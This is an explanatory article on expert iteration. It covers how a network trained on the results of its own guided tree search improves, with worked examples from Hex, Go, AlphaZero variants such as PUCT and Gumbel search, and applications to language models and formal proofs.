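# Expert iteration: training a model on the results of its own guided search

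## The loop and the ideas it rests on

Expert iteration is a method for training a neural network on the results of a search that the network itself guides. The network, called the apprentice, quickly proposes a move, a proof step or a piece of text. The expert is a slower procedure, traditionally a tree search, that runs the apprentice many times and uses far more computation to reach a better decision. Training brings the apprentice closer to the expert's decisions, which makes the next search stronger. Each pass through this cycle is called a round. The name comes from *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017), which used the method to train a program for Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Another team independently developed the same method for Go, and researchers have since applied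 it to computer programming and formal mathematics.

### Imitation, and trial and error

Expert iteration grew out of two older ways to train a decision-maker. Both produce a policy, which is a rule that gives a probability to each possible action in a given situation. The probability of action $a$ in situation $s$ is written $\pi(a|s)$. In Hex, the situation is the arrangement of stones and the actions are the empty cells. A reward scores the outcome, for example 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. A value estimate is a prediction of that outcome from a given situation, such as a 70% chance that black wins.

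Imitation learning trains a policy to do what an expert did in a set of recorded situations. Every example comes with an answer, so learning is fast, but small errors compound. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain that one mistake can take the learner into situations the expert never met, where its training is of little use and further mistakes follow. If the learner errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the expert's situations, its extra loss over $T$ steps can be as high as $T^2\epsilon$. With a 1% error rate and 50 steps, that is 25 out of a maximum of 50, compared with 0.5 if errors didn't compound.

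Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), lets the learner act, records the situations it gets into, asks the expert what to do in each, and retrains on everything collected so far. The extra cost then grows roughly in line with $T$, provided the expert could recover from the learner's mistakes. This guarantee limits how far the learner can fall behind the expert. The learner could still surpass the expert, but nothing in the training pushes it to. When Anthony and colleagues trained a network this way on the moves of a fixed tree search, the network won 87 of 162 games against that search, which is about level. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) describe the same problem with human experts in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, as a possible "ceiling on the performance" of the trained system.

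Policy-gradient learning needs no expert. It samples actions from the policy, looks at the reward, and directly raises or lowers the probability of the sampled actions. The basic version is REINFORCE, which dates from 1992. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives its update for one attempt $y$ at a problem $x$ as

$$(R(x,y) - b(x))\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x).$$

Here $R$ is the reward and $b$ is a baseline, ideally the average reward on that problem. Moving the network's parameters $\theta$ in the direction given by the last factor makes the attempt more likely. The update therefore makes an attempt more likely if its reward is above $b$ and less likely if it is below.

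*Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) lists the high variance of the gradient estimate as a significant drawback of REINFORCE. A good baseline reduces the variance but does not remove it. Part of the problem is that a single reward covers a long chain of actions, so a win reinforces every move that led to it, including the blunders.

Standard deep reinforcement learning also has trouble discovering good plans. The network picks its moves without looking ahead, so training can reinforce a good plan only after the network has found it by chance. If a plan turns up once in 10,000 games, training has only one example to learn from. Anthony and colleagues criticise this approach for relying on the network both to find plans and to generalise them.

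### One round of the loop

Expert iteration finds good actions through search, a procedure that examines possible continuations before committing to an action. In Hex, the search was Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which simulates many continuations from the current position and runs more simulations for moves that look promising. The program starts with an initial apprentice, which may be random, and builds the first expert by letting that apprentice guide the search. Each round then has four steps.

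1. The current apprentice plays games against itself, and the program collects positions from those games.
2. The expert searches from each position and returns a training target, for instance the move on which the search settled.
3. A new apprentice learns to reproduce the targets, given the positions.
4. The new apprentice replaces the old one inside the search, which gives a new expert.

In the notation of Anthony and colleagues, the apprentice $\hat\pi_{i-1}$ supplies positions and the expert $\pi^*_{i-1}$ labels them. Training on these labels gives a new apprentice, $\hat\pi_i$. The next expert, $\pi^*_i = \pi^*(a|s;\hat\pi_i)$, is a search that takes the new apprentice as an input.

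Steps 1 to 3 are imitation learning, with positions chosen as in DAgger so that the apprentice trains on the ones it actually reaches. Step 4 is the new part, and it gives the apprentice a better expert to imitate each round. Without this step, the variant that keeps the data from all earlier rounds would be DAgger with a fixed expert.

In each round, the next apprentice can improve by at most the expert's lead over the current apprentice, which guides the expert's search. How much of that improvement it achieves depends on how accurately it imitates the expert. The loop can therefore stall if the search doesn't improve on the apprentice's own output, or if the network can't learn what the search found. Each search result applies to only one position, but the apprentice generalises it to similar positions that haven't been searched. The apprentice also runs quickly enough for the next search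 to use it repeatedly.

Anthony and colleagues compare this with human thinking, where fast intuition suggests which lines to study and slow, deliberate study improves the intuition.

The search in expert iteration must be able to work out what each action would lead to, so the method needs a model of the environment. In a review that the machine-learning conference NIPS published with *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017), one reviewer objected that this requirement gives up the main attraction of methods that learn from experience alone. The objection matters little for board games, where the rules are the model, but it would matter a lot in much of the physical world. The same reviewer asked what guaranteed that the known drawbacks of reinforcement learning would not affect expert iteration too. The paper provides experiments on that point but no proof.

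The loop also needs a verifier, an automatic check that determines whether an attempt succeeded. In Hex, the rules provide this check, since black wins if an unbroken chain of black stones joins north to south. In other domains, the verifier can be a proof checker, unit tests for code or an answer key.

### Two teams in 2017

DeepMind independently developed the same loop and applied it to Go in the program AlphaGo Zero. Anthony and colleagues published their first version after DeepMind had submitted its paper but before that paper appeared. Silver and colleagues describe the search as a "policy improvement operator" because it takes the network's move probabilities and returns better ones. They trace the idea back to policy iteration, a classic algorithm that alternates between estimating how good the current policy is and improving it, and to earlier work that trained policies on the winning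 moves of a simple search.

One of the NIPS reviewers could not see a major distinction between expert iteration and the original AlphaGo, which also combined networks with MCTS. The two differ in what trains the policy. AlphaGo's policy network learned from human games and then by policy gradient, and its designers combined it with search only afterwards, for play. In expert iteration, the network trains on the search's decisions.

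### Text and proofs as moves

A language model is also a policy. Given a prompt and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), and the probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. An action can be a single token or, as in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026), the entire response. The second definition suits a verifier that checks only finished answers.

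Supervised fine-tuning takes a model already trained on a large body of text and trains it further on example answers, making each token of those answers more likely. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, contrast its fixed set of example answers with reinforcement learning, where the changing model keeps generating new data. Expert iteration with language models falls between the two. Each round of training is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, but the example answers change between rounds because a better model has helped to produce them.

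Expert iteration differs less from policy gradients here than it did in Hex. With a reward of 1 for success, 0 for failure and a baseline of zero, the failures drop out of the REINFORCE formula, leaving the direction that fine-tuning on the successes would take. The remaining differences are practical. Expert iteration typically collects a large batch before it trains, and its expert may use search or repair to reach answers that the model would rarely produce in a single attempt. A policy gradient with a nonzero baseline also uses the failures, by making them less likely.

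Formal mathematics is again closer to a board game. A proof assistant is a program in which users write mathematics in a formal language and the computer checks every step. The most important one here is Lean. It displays a proof state, which lists what the user may assume and what remains to be proved. A tactic is a proof step, a small program that changes this state. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) shows a tactic that defines $p$ as the smallest factor of $n!+1$, a common first step in proving that there are infinitely many primes. According to Lean's language reference, a successful tactic may leave subgoals, and the proof is complete when none remain. The tactics build a full formal proof, which Lean's core program, the kernel, checks independently.

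So the proof state replaces the board, the tactic replaces the move, and the kernel is the verifier. The fit is imperfect because a Hex player chooses among a limited number of empty cells, whereas a tactic can contain any mathematical expression. Polu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, therefore describe the action space as infinite and have a language model write candidate tactics for the search to try.

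### "Rollout" and pass@k

The word "rollout" changed meaning when it moved from games to language models. In MCTS, a rollout is a quick playout from a new node of the search tree to the end of the game. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe rollouts as "fast, random games" that Go programs used to predict the winner from a position. In language-model work, a rollout is a whole sampled attempt at a task, which may be one answer or a long episode in which the model calls tools and reads their output. The training software *Miles v0.1* (2026) counts either one as a single "trajectory". A sampled attempt that passes the check may become training text, whereas a playout helps to score a position and its moves never become examples for the apprentice to copy. AlphaGo Zero replaces playouts with its network's value estimate, but every game it plays against itself is a rollout in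 the language-model sense.

The usual yardstick for repeated attempts is pass@k, the share of problems solved by at least one of $k$ attempts. Running exactly $k$ attempts per problem gives a jumpy figure, so Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, draw a larger number $n$, count the $c$ correct ones, and average this quantity over the problems:

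$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts picked at random from the $n$ are all wrong. With 10 attempts, 2 of them correct, and $k=5$, the formula gives $1 - 56/252$, or about 78%. Using the 20% success rate to compute $1 - 0.8^5$ instead gives 67%, but Chen and colleagues show that this method is biased.

Their model Codex, which writes Python, solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100. Drawing 100 samples and keeping one that passes the unit tests therefore solves far more problems than sampling the model once, and it requires no tree search. This procedure can serve as the expert in expert iteration wherever tests exist. Values of $k$ are not always comparable across papers. For Polu and colleagues, one attempt is an entire proof search, with up to 512 expansions and 8 sampled tactics at each.

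### What the name covers now

Polu and colleagues define expert iteration as "proof search interleaved with learning" and, more broadly, as repeatedly training models on trajectories the models sampled earlier. They credit the idea to the AlphaGo Zero paper. Their search is best-first, meaning it always expands the most promising open goal, and it does not use the simulations of Monte Carlo tree search.

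Later work often does without tree search. In *Compile to Compress* (2026), a theorem prover revises its last failed proof until one version is correct or the budget runs out, then trains on the successes. *AuXSpec* (2026) trains a model to write formal specifications for programs. It samples one chain of drafts per problem and task, with up to 8 repairs (16 in the last of its three rounds), and accepted 4,960 of 12,225 chains. *OPV* (2025) trains a model to find errors in written reasoning. It samples several critiques, keeps those that locate the error where human annotators did, and retrains. Some of the samples come from other, stronger models, so part of the expert does not improve when the apprentice does.

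These procedures still have both halves of the 2017 loop. Extra computation and a check produce better outputs than the model gives in one try, and the model then trains on those outputs. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) departs further from the original with "non-parametric expert iteration", in which the model's parameters stay frozen and each round passes on only a written record of what earlier rounds found. That may be a good way to run a long task, but it leaves out the second half of the loop, because no apprentice model is trained on the results.

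## How the apprentice steers the expert's search

A 9×9 Hex board has 81 opening moves and 80 replies to each, so even a search with thousands of simulations can explore only a tiny fraction of the possible games. The search's strength depends on which continuations it tries. The apprentice guides that choice by giving each move a probability, called the prior. In most later programs, it also estimates how good the resulting positions are.

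### One simulation

Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree in which each node is a position and each edge is a move. The current position is the root. For every move $a$ in position $s$, the program stores $n(s,a)$, the number of simulations that have passed through the move, and $r(s,a)$, the sum of their rewards. The reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, so the move's win rate so far is $W(s,a)=r(s,a)/n(s,a)$. The number of visits to the position itself is $n(s)$. Each simulation has four stages.

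1. Selection: starting at the root, the program repeatedly takes the move with the highest score under a fixed formula, until it takes one that leads out of the tree.
2. Expansion: it adds the position it has reached to the tree as a new node.
3. Evaluation: it estimates how good that position is. The classic way is a playout, often with random moves.
4. Backup: it goes back along the path to the root, adding one to the visit count of each move on the way and adding the result to that move's total.

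The new totals then influence the next simulation. After the last simulation, the program plays the root move with the most visits. Win rate is less reliable, because a move can have a win rate of 100% after one lucky simulation.

The usual selection formula is UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds for trees":

$$\mathrm{UCT}(s,a)=W(s,a)+c_b\sqrt{\log n(s)\,/\,n(s,a)}.$$

The first term favours moves that have done well, and the second favours moves with few visits. The constant $c_b$ sets the balance between them; Anthony and colleagues used 0.25 in their plain Hex search. Suppose the search has visited a position 1,000 times. One move has won 60 of 100 simulations and scores 0.67. Another has won only 5 of 10 but scores 0.71, so the search tries it next. If that simulation is a loss, its score drops to 0.65 and the first move again has the higher score. A move with no visits has an infinite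 score, so the search tries every move once before repeating any.

Early in the search, each win rate comes from only one or two random games and is mostly noise, so the Hex program also used RAVE (rapid action value estimation), which credits a move with the results of simulations that played it at any later point. This works in Hex because a cell worth taking later is often worth taking now. The weight on the RAVE estimate falls as the search collects direct results for the move, to about 30% after 10,000 visits to a position.

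### Adding the prior

To bring in the apprentice, Anthony and colleagues ran the network once on each new node, stored its move probabilities there, and added a bonus to the selection formula:

$$\mathrm{UCT}(s,a)+w_a\,\frac{\hat\pi(a|s)}{n(s,a)+1}.$$

Tuning led them to $w_a=100$, which is close to the average number of visits per root move when 81 moves share 10,000 simulations.

For a move with a prior of 0.7, the bonus is 70 before the first visit, 35 after one visit, 7 after nine and 0.7 after 99. A win rate can't exceed 1, so the simulation results hardly matter for the first few dozen visits. A move with a prior of 0.01 has a bonus of 0.5 after its first visit, and the higher-prior move's bonus doesn't fall that low until its 139th. If the two moves win equally often, the higher-prior move gets roughly a hundred visits before the other gets its second. After 999 visits, however, its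 bonus is only 0.07, so a move whose win rate is ten points higher will overtake it.

The priors in this formula were much sharper than the network's raw output. The team had no reason to think the best bonus would be proportional to the raw probability, so they also tuned a "temperature", which controls how strongly the network's output favours its top moves. They chose 0.1, which raises each probability to the tenth power and rescales the results to add up to 1. A move with a raw probability of 0.4 then has about 18 times the prior of a move with 0.3.

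The apprentice influenced only the part of each simulation inside the tree. The playouts stayed uniformly random, as in the plain search. Calling the network at every playout move would have made the search far slower. In *Biasing MCTS with Features for General Games*, Soemers, Piette and Browne (2019) used a linear function of simple board patterns as the apprentice. It guides selection and is fast enough that it can also choose playout moves. They suggest switching to random moves late in a playout to save time.

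Anthony and colleagues tested the bonus with the network that played about as well as the plain search it was trained to imitate. Guided by this network, the search won 97% of its games against the plain version. Calling the network made the search about half as fast, so the natural comparison is a plain search with twice as many simulations, which won only 56% of its games against the original plain search. The extra time was clearly better spent on the network, at least against an opponent with no learned knowledge of the game.

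### From playouts to a value network

Random playouts are a crude way to judge a position because most of them will miss a win that depends on one precise sequence of moves. A value network instead estimates the result directly from the position. This reduces how deep the search has to go, in addition to the policy network narrowing it to fewer moves.

The Hex team kept the playouts and combined them with the network's estimates. They added another term to the selection formula, $w_v\hat Q(s,a)$, where $\hat Q(s,a)$ is the average of the network's estimates over all simulations that passed through the move, and $w_v$ was 0.75. A value network needed more than 100,000 independent samples to avoid severe overfitting, and generating that many games between experts would have taken too much computation. The team instead trained the network on games between apprentices, which take far less computation,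 but their results reflect weaker play.

AlphaGo Zero uses no playouts. A single network returns both the move probabilities and a value, and the search calls it once for each new position. Anthony and colleagues estimate that the program had roughly 100,000 times as much training computation as the Hex program. This allowed it to learn its value estimates from games played by the expert itself.

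A value network makes errors, and how much they harm a search depends partly on how the search combines the network's estimates. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) introduced AlphaZero, which extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). They argue that MCTS averages the estimates below each move, so errors in opposite directions tend to cancel. Traditional chess programs take the best outcome for whichever side is to move, which can carry the largest single error up to the root. This reasoning is not experimental evidence for averaging. AlphaZero did search selectively, examining 80,000 chess positions a second against 70 million for the leading program Stockfish, and it lost none of their 100 games.

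### PUCT and noise at the root

AlphaGo Zero's selection rule, PUCT, builds the prior into the exploration term instead of adding a separate bonus. It picks the move with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a)+c_{\text{puct}}\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

Here $Q$ is the average value of the simulations through the move, $P$ is the prior, $N$ counts visits, and the sum runs over all moves in the position. The second term shrinks as the search visits the move and grows slowly as it visits the other moves. As in Hex, the prior dominates at first and the simulation results dominate later.

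Unlike the Hex rule, PUCT does not force the search to try each move once. AlphaGo Zero starts an unvisited move at $Q=0$, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Suppose such a move has a prior of 0.0001, $c_{\text{puct}}$ is 1, and the search already has a move worth 0.1. The unvisited move's score is $0.0001\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the total number of simulations so far, and it takes a million simulations to reach 0.1. AlphaGo Zero used 1,600 simulations per move, so its search would never try the unvisited move, even if that move won the game outright.

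The apprentice trains on how often the search visited each move, so a move with no visits gets an even lower prior in the next round. Repeated rounds could therefore make a mistake in the first apprentice permanent.

To prevent this, Silver and colleagues added random noise to the priors at the root during self-play. The search uses $P(s,a)=0.75\,p_a+0.25\,\eta_a$, where $p_a$ is the network's probability and the noise $\eta$ comes from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random shares that add up to 1. With the distribution's parameter set to 0.03, most of the noise falls on a few moves, which change from one search to the next. If the neglected move in the example receives 30% of the noise, its prior rises to about 0.075 and the search tries it almost at once. The search can still drop the move if it turns out to be bad. AlphaZero scaled this parameter inversely to the typical number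 of legal moves, using 0.3 for chess, 0.15 for shogi and 0.03 for Go.

The Hex program used no root noise, because its UCT term already sends at least one simulation through every root move. But one random playout is weak evidence of a move's strength. Anthony and colleagues say they don't know whether noise would have helped.

### Too few simulations

Root noise allows the search to find a neglected move, but with few simulations the search's decision can still be worse than the apprentice's own. Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022) give a small example in *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel*. Three moves have true values of 0, 0 and 1 and priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Sampling a move from the prior earns 0.2 on average, but a search that examines only the two most probable moves and plays the better one earns nothing, because both are worth 0. They note that Dirichlet noise doesn't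 guarantee an improvement either, since it may spoil a prior that was already optimal.

Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, explain why the number of simulations matters so much. They show that the visit counts produced by PUCT approximate the solution to a precise problem. Let $q(a)$ be the search's value for each move, $\pi_\theta$ the prior and $N$ the number of simulations. The problem is to find the policy $y$ that maximises

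$$\sum_a q(a)\,y(a)-\lambda_N\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta,y),\qquad \lambda_N=c\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{|A|+N}.$$

The first term is the average value of playing according to $y$, and the second penalises moving away from the prior. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they are identical. $|A|$ is the number of available moves, and $c$ is the constant from PUCT. Once simulations outnumber moves, the weight $\lambda_N$ shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so the values count for more and the prior for less. Maximising value with a penalty of this kind is called regularised policy optimisation, and several policy-gradient methods do it without search.

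The exact solution is

$$\bar\pi(a)=\lambda_N\,\frac{\pi_\theta(a)}{\alpha-q(a)},$$

where $\alpha$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each prior probability is multiplied by a factor that rises with the move's value. If the values are right, the result is therefore at least as good as the prior.

Visit counts only approximate this solution, and the approximation is poor when simulations are few. Treating the exact solution as fixed during the search, Grill and colleagues prove that no move's share of the visits can be off by more than $(|A|-1)/(|A|+N)$. With 18 moves, that limit is 74 percentage points after 5 simulations, 25 points after 50 and 2 points after 800. They give three reasons for the trouble:

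- When the search discovers a strong continuation, it may need many more simulations before the visit counts reflect it.
- Counts are whole numbers, so a handful of visits can express only a few different probabilities.
- A move that the search never visits can't benefit from it at all.

They instead calculate $\bar\pi$ directly from the values and use it in place of the visit counts. They tested this on the video game Ms. Pac-Man, which has at most 18 actions, using a scaled-down version of MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns a model of the environment instead of relying on known rules. With 5 simulations per step, the modified program learned faster than the original and finished with a much higher score. From about 24 simulations, the two were close. At 5 simulations, most of the gain came from using $\bar\pi$ as the training target, which fits the explanation that the visit counts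 were the problem. At 50, it came mostly from using $\bar\pi$ inside the search, perhaps because positions deep in the tree still get few visits even when the root gets many.

### The Gumbel repair

The formula for $\bar\pi$ needs a value for every move, but a short search has values only for the moves it visited. In the three-move example, it would still have no value for the winning move. Danihelka and colleagues therefore changed how the search chooses its candidates. Their method uses Gumbel variables, which are random numbers from a particular lopsided distribution. If you add an independent Gumbel variable $g(a)$ to the logarithm of each move's probability, the move with the highest total is a random draw from the policy. The $n$ moves with the highest totals are a random draw of $n$ moves from the policy without replacement.

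In the simplest version, the search visits each of these $n$ candidates once to obtain its value $q(a)$, and then plays the candidate with the highest

$$g(a)+\log\pi(a)+\sigma(q(a)),$$

where $\sigma$ is any function that rises with $q$. The random numbers must be the same ones that picked the candidates. Call the move with the highest $g(a)+\log\pi(a)$ the default. It is the move that the policy would have played on that draw, and it is always among the candidates. Adding $\sigma(q(a))$ can displace the default only in favour of a move with a higher value. The choice is thus at least as good as the policy's on every draw, and so on average too.

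In the three-move example, two candidates drawn this way include the winning move about 49% of the time. With the weight Danihelka and colleagues give to values, the search always plays the winning move when it is a candidate. The average result is 0.49, compared with 0.2 for the prior alone and 0 for a search of the two most probable moves.

When a single visit gives only a rough value, the method uses Sequential Halving, a procedure for finding the best of several uncertain options. With 200 simulations and 16 candidates, it runs four phases of about 50 simulations each. Each phase divides its simulations equally among the remaining candidates, then drops the worse half. Danihelka and colleagues argue that this suits the root better than PUCT, because the rule behind PUCT is designed for good results over all the moves tried during the search, while at the root only the final choice matters.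 *MiniZero* (2023) explains that visit counts over so few moves can't serve as the training target, so the method uses the values instead.

On 9×9 Go, ordinary MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while the Gumbel version learned reliably with just 2. Each result comes from only two training runs, but the gap is large. Ten runs on Ms. Pac-Man gave a similar result, with ordinary MuZero failing at 4 or fewer simulations. *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022) added the Gumbel method to a MuZero variant that handles random events. The modified variant learned well with 2 simulations, while the original apparently could not.

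The Gumbel fix matters much less when the search has ample simulations. At 400 per move, the Gumbel versions matched or slightly exceeded the originals on full-size Go and chess. The proof also assumes correct values, and a neural network's estimates can be wrong. Even so, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a provable improvement over the prior as unusual among variants of MCTS, many of which are mainly rules of thumb. PUCT is still used alongside the Gumbel method. Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, run board-game searches of 50 simulations with a PUCT rule and turn the results into training text for language models.

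### Search without a tree

All of these methods store visit counts and values in a tree, which helps only if simulations keep returning to the same nodes. In a game with dice or a vast number of possible actions, most simulations soon reach positions that no earlier simulation has visited. *Policy Gradient Search* (Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues, 2019) replaces the tree with a temporary copy of the apprentice that learns during the search.

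The copy starts each game identical to the apprentice. Every simulation passes through the root, so PUCT picks the first move and the copy picks the rest. The simulation stops once its sequence of moves differs from those of all earlier simulations. A value network then scores the final position between −1 and 1, and a REINFORCE step updates the copy, using that score as the reward and a baseline of zero.

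Since the copy is a neural network, changing it also affects similar positions that the search hasn't reached, unlike updating a table of counts. Updating the whole network would have made each simulation take three to four times as much computation, so the team updated only the final layers that produce the move probabilities. This made the extra computation negligible.

"Policy Gradient Search: Online Planning and Expert Iteration without Search Trees" compares three searches on Hex, each with the same networks and 800 simulations per move. In the simplest, the unchanged apprentice chose every move of a simulation after the first. Policy Gradient Search, which adapts those moves during the search, was on average about 65 Elo points stronger, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. MCTS, which builds a tree, was about 20 points stronger again, so adapting the moves gave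 most of the benefit of a tree.

Early in one training run from the same experiments, the MCTS expert was 481 Elo points stronger than the apprentice network that guided it. Its lead fell to 244 points by the halfway point and 171 by the end. This lead limits how much the next apprentice can gain, so a fixed number of simulations offers less improvement as the apprentice gets stronger.

Policy Gradient Search also worked as the expert in expert iteration. Starting from random play on a 9×9 board, it produced an agent that beat MoHex 2.0, then the strongest open-source Hex program, by 375 games to 273. The agent used 800 simulations per move, while MoHex used 10,000. An agent trained with the simple search lost to MoHex by 540 games to 108, and one trained with MCTS was stronger than both other agents. These comparisons were possible because tree search works well in Hex. The method's main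 appeal is for problems with random events or continuous actions, which the team left to future work.

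## How search results are condensed into training data

A Hex search of 10,000 simulations can build a tree of nearly 10,000 positions, each with visit counts and win rates. From each search, the program keeps only the chosen move or one number for each cell of the board to train the apprentice. At four bytes per number, 81 cells take 324 bytes, and Anthony and colleagues put the size of a record at "well under 1KB". Because the records are so small, many machines can search separate positions and send back their results over a slow connection.

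Records this small leave out a lot, so the apprentice's strength depends on what the program keeps from each search. It also depends on which positions the program searches.

### The chosen move or the visit shares

The simplest training target is the chosen move $a^*$, the one with the most visits. Training adjusts the apprentice $\pi$ to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far its output is from the target. For the chosen move, the loss is

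$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{move}}=-\log\pi(a^*|s).$$

This loss is zero if the apprentice gives the chosen move a probability of 1, and it rises as that probability falls. The probabilities of the other moves don't affect it.

Anthony and colleagues proposed training on the share of visits that each move received, $n(s,a)/n(s)$. The loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{visits}}=-\sum_a\frac{n(s,a)}{n(s)}\log\pi(a|s).$$

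Suppose a search divides its visits among three moves in the proportions 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05. Two apprentices both assign the first move a probability of 0.5 but assign different probabilities to the other two.

| | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 | Chosen-move loss | Visit-share loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit shares | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 | | |
| Apprentice A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Apprentice B | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.69 | 1.27 |

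The chosen-move loss is the same for both, but the visit-share loss is much higher for B, which gives more probability to a move the search rarely visited than to one it visited often. The lowest possible visit-share loss here is 0.82, which an apprentice reaches by matching the shares exactly, so A has almost nothing left to learn from this position.

Training on visit shares also penalizes some mistakes more than others. Suppose a position has two moves and the apprentice gives one of them a probability of 0.8. If the search split its visits 51 to 49, favoring the less-visited move instead of the other adds only 0.03 to the visit-share loss. If the split was 95 to 5, it adds 1.25. The chosen-move loss rises by 1.39 in both cases, even though the first mistake probably makes no difference to the game. Training on visit shares therefore tends to direct the network's limited capacity to positions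 where the choice matters.

A program can also use a target between these two. Molfetta and colleagues give the general formula, which raises each visit count to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. $T=1$ gives the visit shares, and as $T$ approaches zero, the target approaches the chosen move alone. With $T=0.5$, the shares in the example become roughly 0.74, 0.25 and 0.01.

To compare the two targets, Anthony and colleagues trained a network on each, using the same 100,000 searched positions. The expert was MCTS with no network to guide it. The networks predicted its moves almost equally well, with error rates of 47.0% for the chosen-move network and 47.7% for the visit-share network. Yet the visit-share network was stronger by 50 ± 13 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 57% of games between them. Since it made slightly more errors, its errors were probably less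 harmful. The team inferred this from the match results and did not measure how much individual mistakes hurt play.

In these matches, each network played its most probable move. The team chose this rule because one target might produce a network with more sharply peaked probabilities than the other, which would have distorted a comparison based on randomly sampled moves. The 50 points therefore reflect only the quality of each network's first choice.

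### Why the other moves matter

The apprentice's other probabilities also matter in expert iteration, because the next search uses all of them as its prior. In the Hex program, the search raises each probability to the tenth power before rescaling, which exaggerates the difference between apprentices A and B. Under A, the second move gets a prior of about 0.10 and the third gets practically zero. Under B, the two priors are swapped.

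The program gives the prior a weight of 100, so B's search starts with a bonus of nearly 10 for the weak third move and almost none for the second. The search will try the second move at least once, but it may need many simulations to correct for these bonuses. If a deeper search would have shown the second move to be best, B's prior makes that harder to discover.

A network trained only on chosen moves can still learn something about the alternatives, because its training data includes many similar positions in which the search chose different kinds of moves. But the network has to infer this from many searches, while visit shares provide a direct comparison of the moves in each position.

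*Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, by Grill and colleagues, describes a drawback of visit shares. The shares depend on the rule that the search uses to select moves, so changing the rule also changes what the apprentice learns. For example, AlphaGo Zero's root noise sends extra simulations to randomly favoured moves, and those visits enter the training target even if the moves prove to be bad. A target calculated from the search's values is less sensitive to how the search divided its simulations among moves.

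The Gumbel version of AlphaZero already trains on values, but it needs values for moves the search never tried. According to *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026), the algorithm uses the search's estimates for visited moves, and the value network helps estimate the rest. All unvisited moves in a position get the same estimate, so they still differ in the training target only because of their priors.

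### Which positions to search

The program must also decide which positions deserve an expensive search. DAgger, the imitation method from which expert iteration takes this step, uses situations that the learner itself reaches. Ross and colleagues show why in a bound on the learner's extra cost over $T$ steps:

$$\text{extra cost}\le u\,T\,\epsilon.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the learner's error rate, and $u$ is the most that a single mistake can add to the total penalty if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With a 1% error rate over 50 steps and $u=2$, the added penalty is at most 1, compared with 25 when training only on situations the expert reaches. The tighter bound holds only if $\epsilon$ is the error rate in situations the learner itself reaches, so the training data has to cover them.

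The situations a beginner reaches can make poor training data, however, because a better player would never get into many of them. Ross and colleagues therefore let the expert make some moves during data collection. They report that the simplest schedule, in which the expert makes every move in the first round and none after that, often works best.

Anthony and colleagues followed a similar schedule in Hex. For the first 100,000 positions, they had plain MCTS play games with only 1,000 simulations per move, which saved time and produced more varied positions. They took only one position from each game, because near-duplicates from the same game encourage overfitting, and searched it with the full 10,000 simulations. They then trained the visit-share network and had it play the games for the next batch, repeating this until they had added three batches of 100,000 positions.

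The final network was 120 Elo points stronger than the first, enough to win about two-thirds of games against it. Some of this gain must come from having four times as much data. The team didn't train a comparison network on 300,000 extra positions from MCTS games, so the experiment doesn't show how much the choice of positions contributed.

Without any search, the network played about as well as the MCTS it had learned to copy, winning 87 of 162 games against it. The MCTS ran 10,000 simulations for every move.

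The first visit-share network disagreed with the search in almost half of the test positions, yet it was only 120 points weaker than a network that could match the search. So most of those disagreements must have been between moves of similar strength.

AlphaGo Zero instead has the search play both sides of every game, and it keeps every position. Unlike in DAgger, the positions come from the expert's play. The expert has to search each position anyway to choose its move, so every position comes with a training target without extra computation. To keep the games varied, programs of this kind usually pick moves at random in proportion to their visit shares, at least in the opening.

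### Giving some positions more weight

Keeping every position gives long games more influence than short ones, because a game of 80 moves supplies four times as many examples as a game of 20. In *Manipulating the Distributions of Experience used for Self-Play Learning in Expert Iteration*, Soemers, Piette and colleagues (2020) tested a correction that multiplies the loss for each position by the average game length divided by the length of the game it came from. If the average is 40 moves, positions from the 20-move game count double and those from the 80-move game count half, so both games have the same total weight.

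They also tested two ways of concentrating on positions where the apprentice disagrees with the expert. The first, prioritised replay, draws these positions more often from the stored data. It measures disagreement by summing the differences between the apprentice's probabilities and the visit shares. In the three-move example above, the sum is 0.2 for apprentice A and 0.7 for B. With the experiment's settings, the program would draw a position with a disagreement of 0.7 almost twice as often as one with 0.2. It then gives the extra draws a lower weight to partly offset the distortion.

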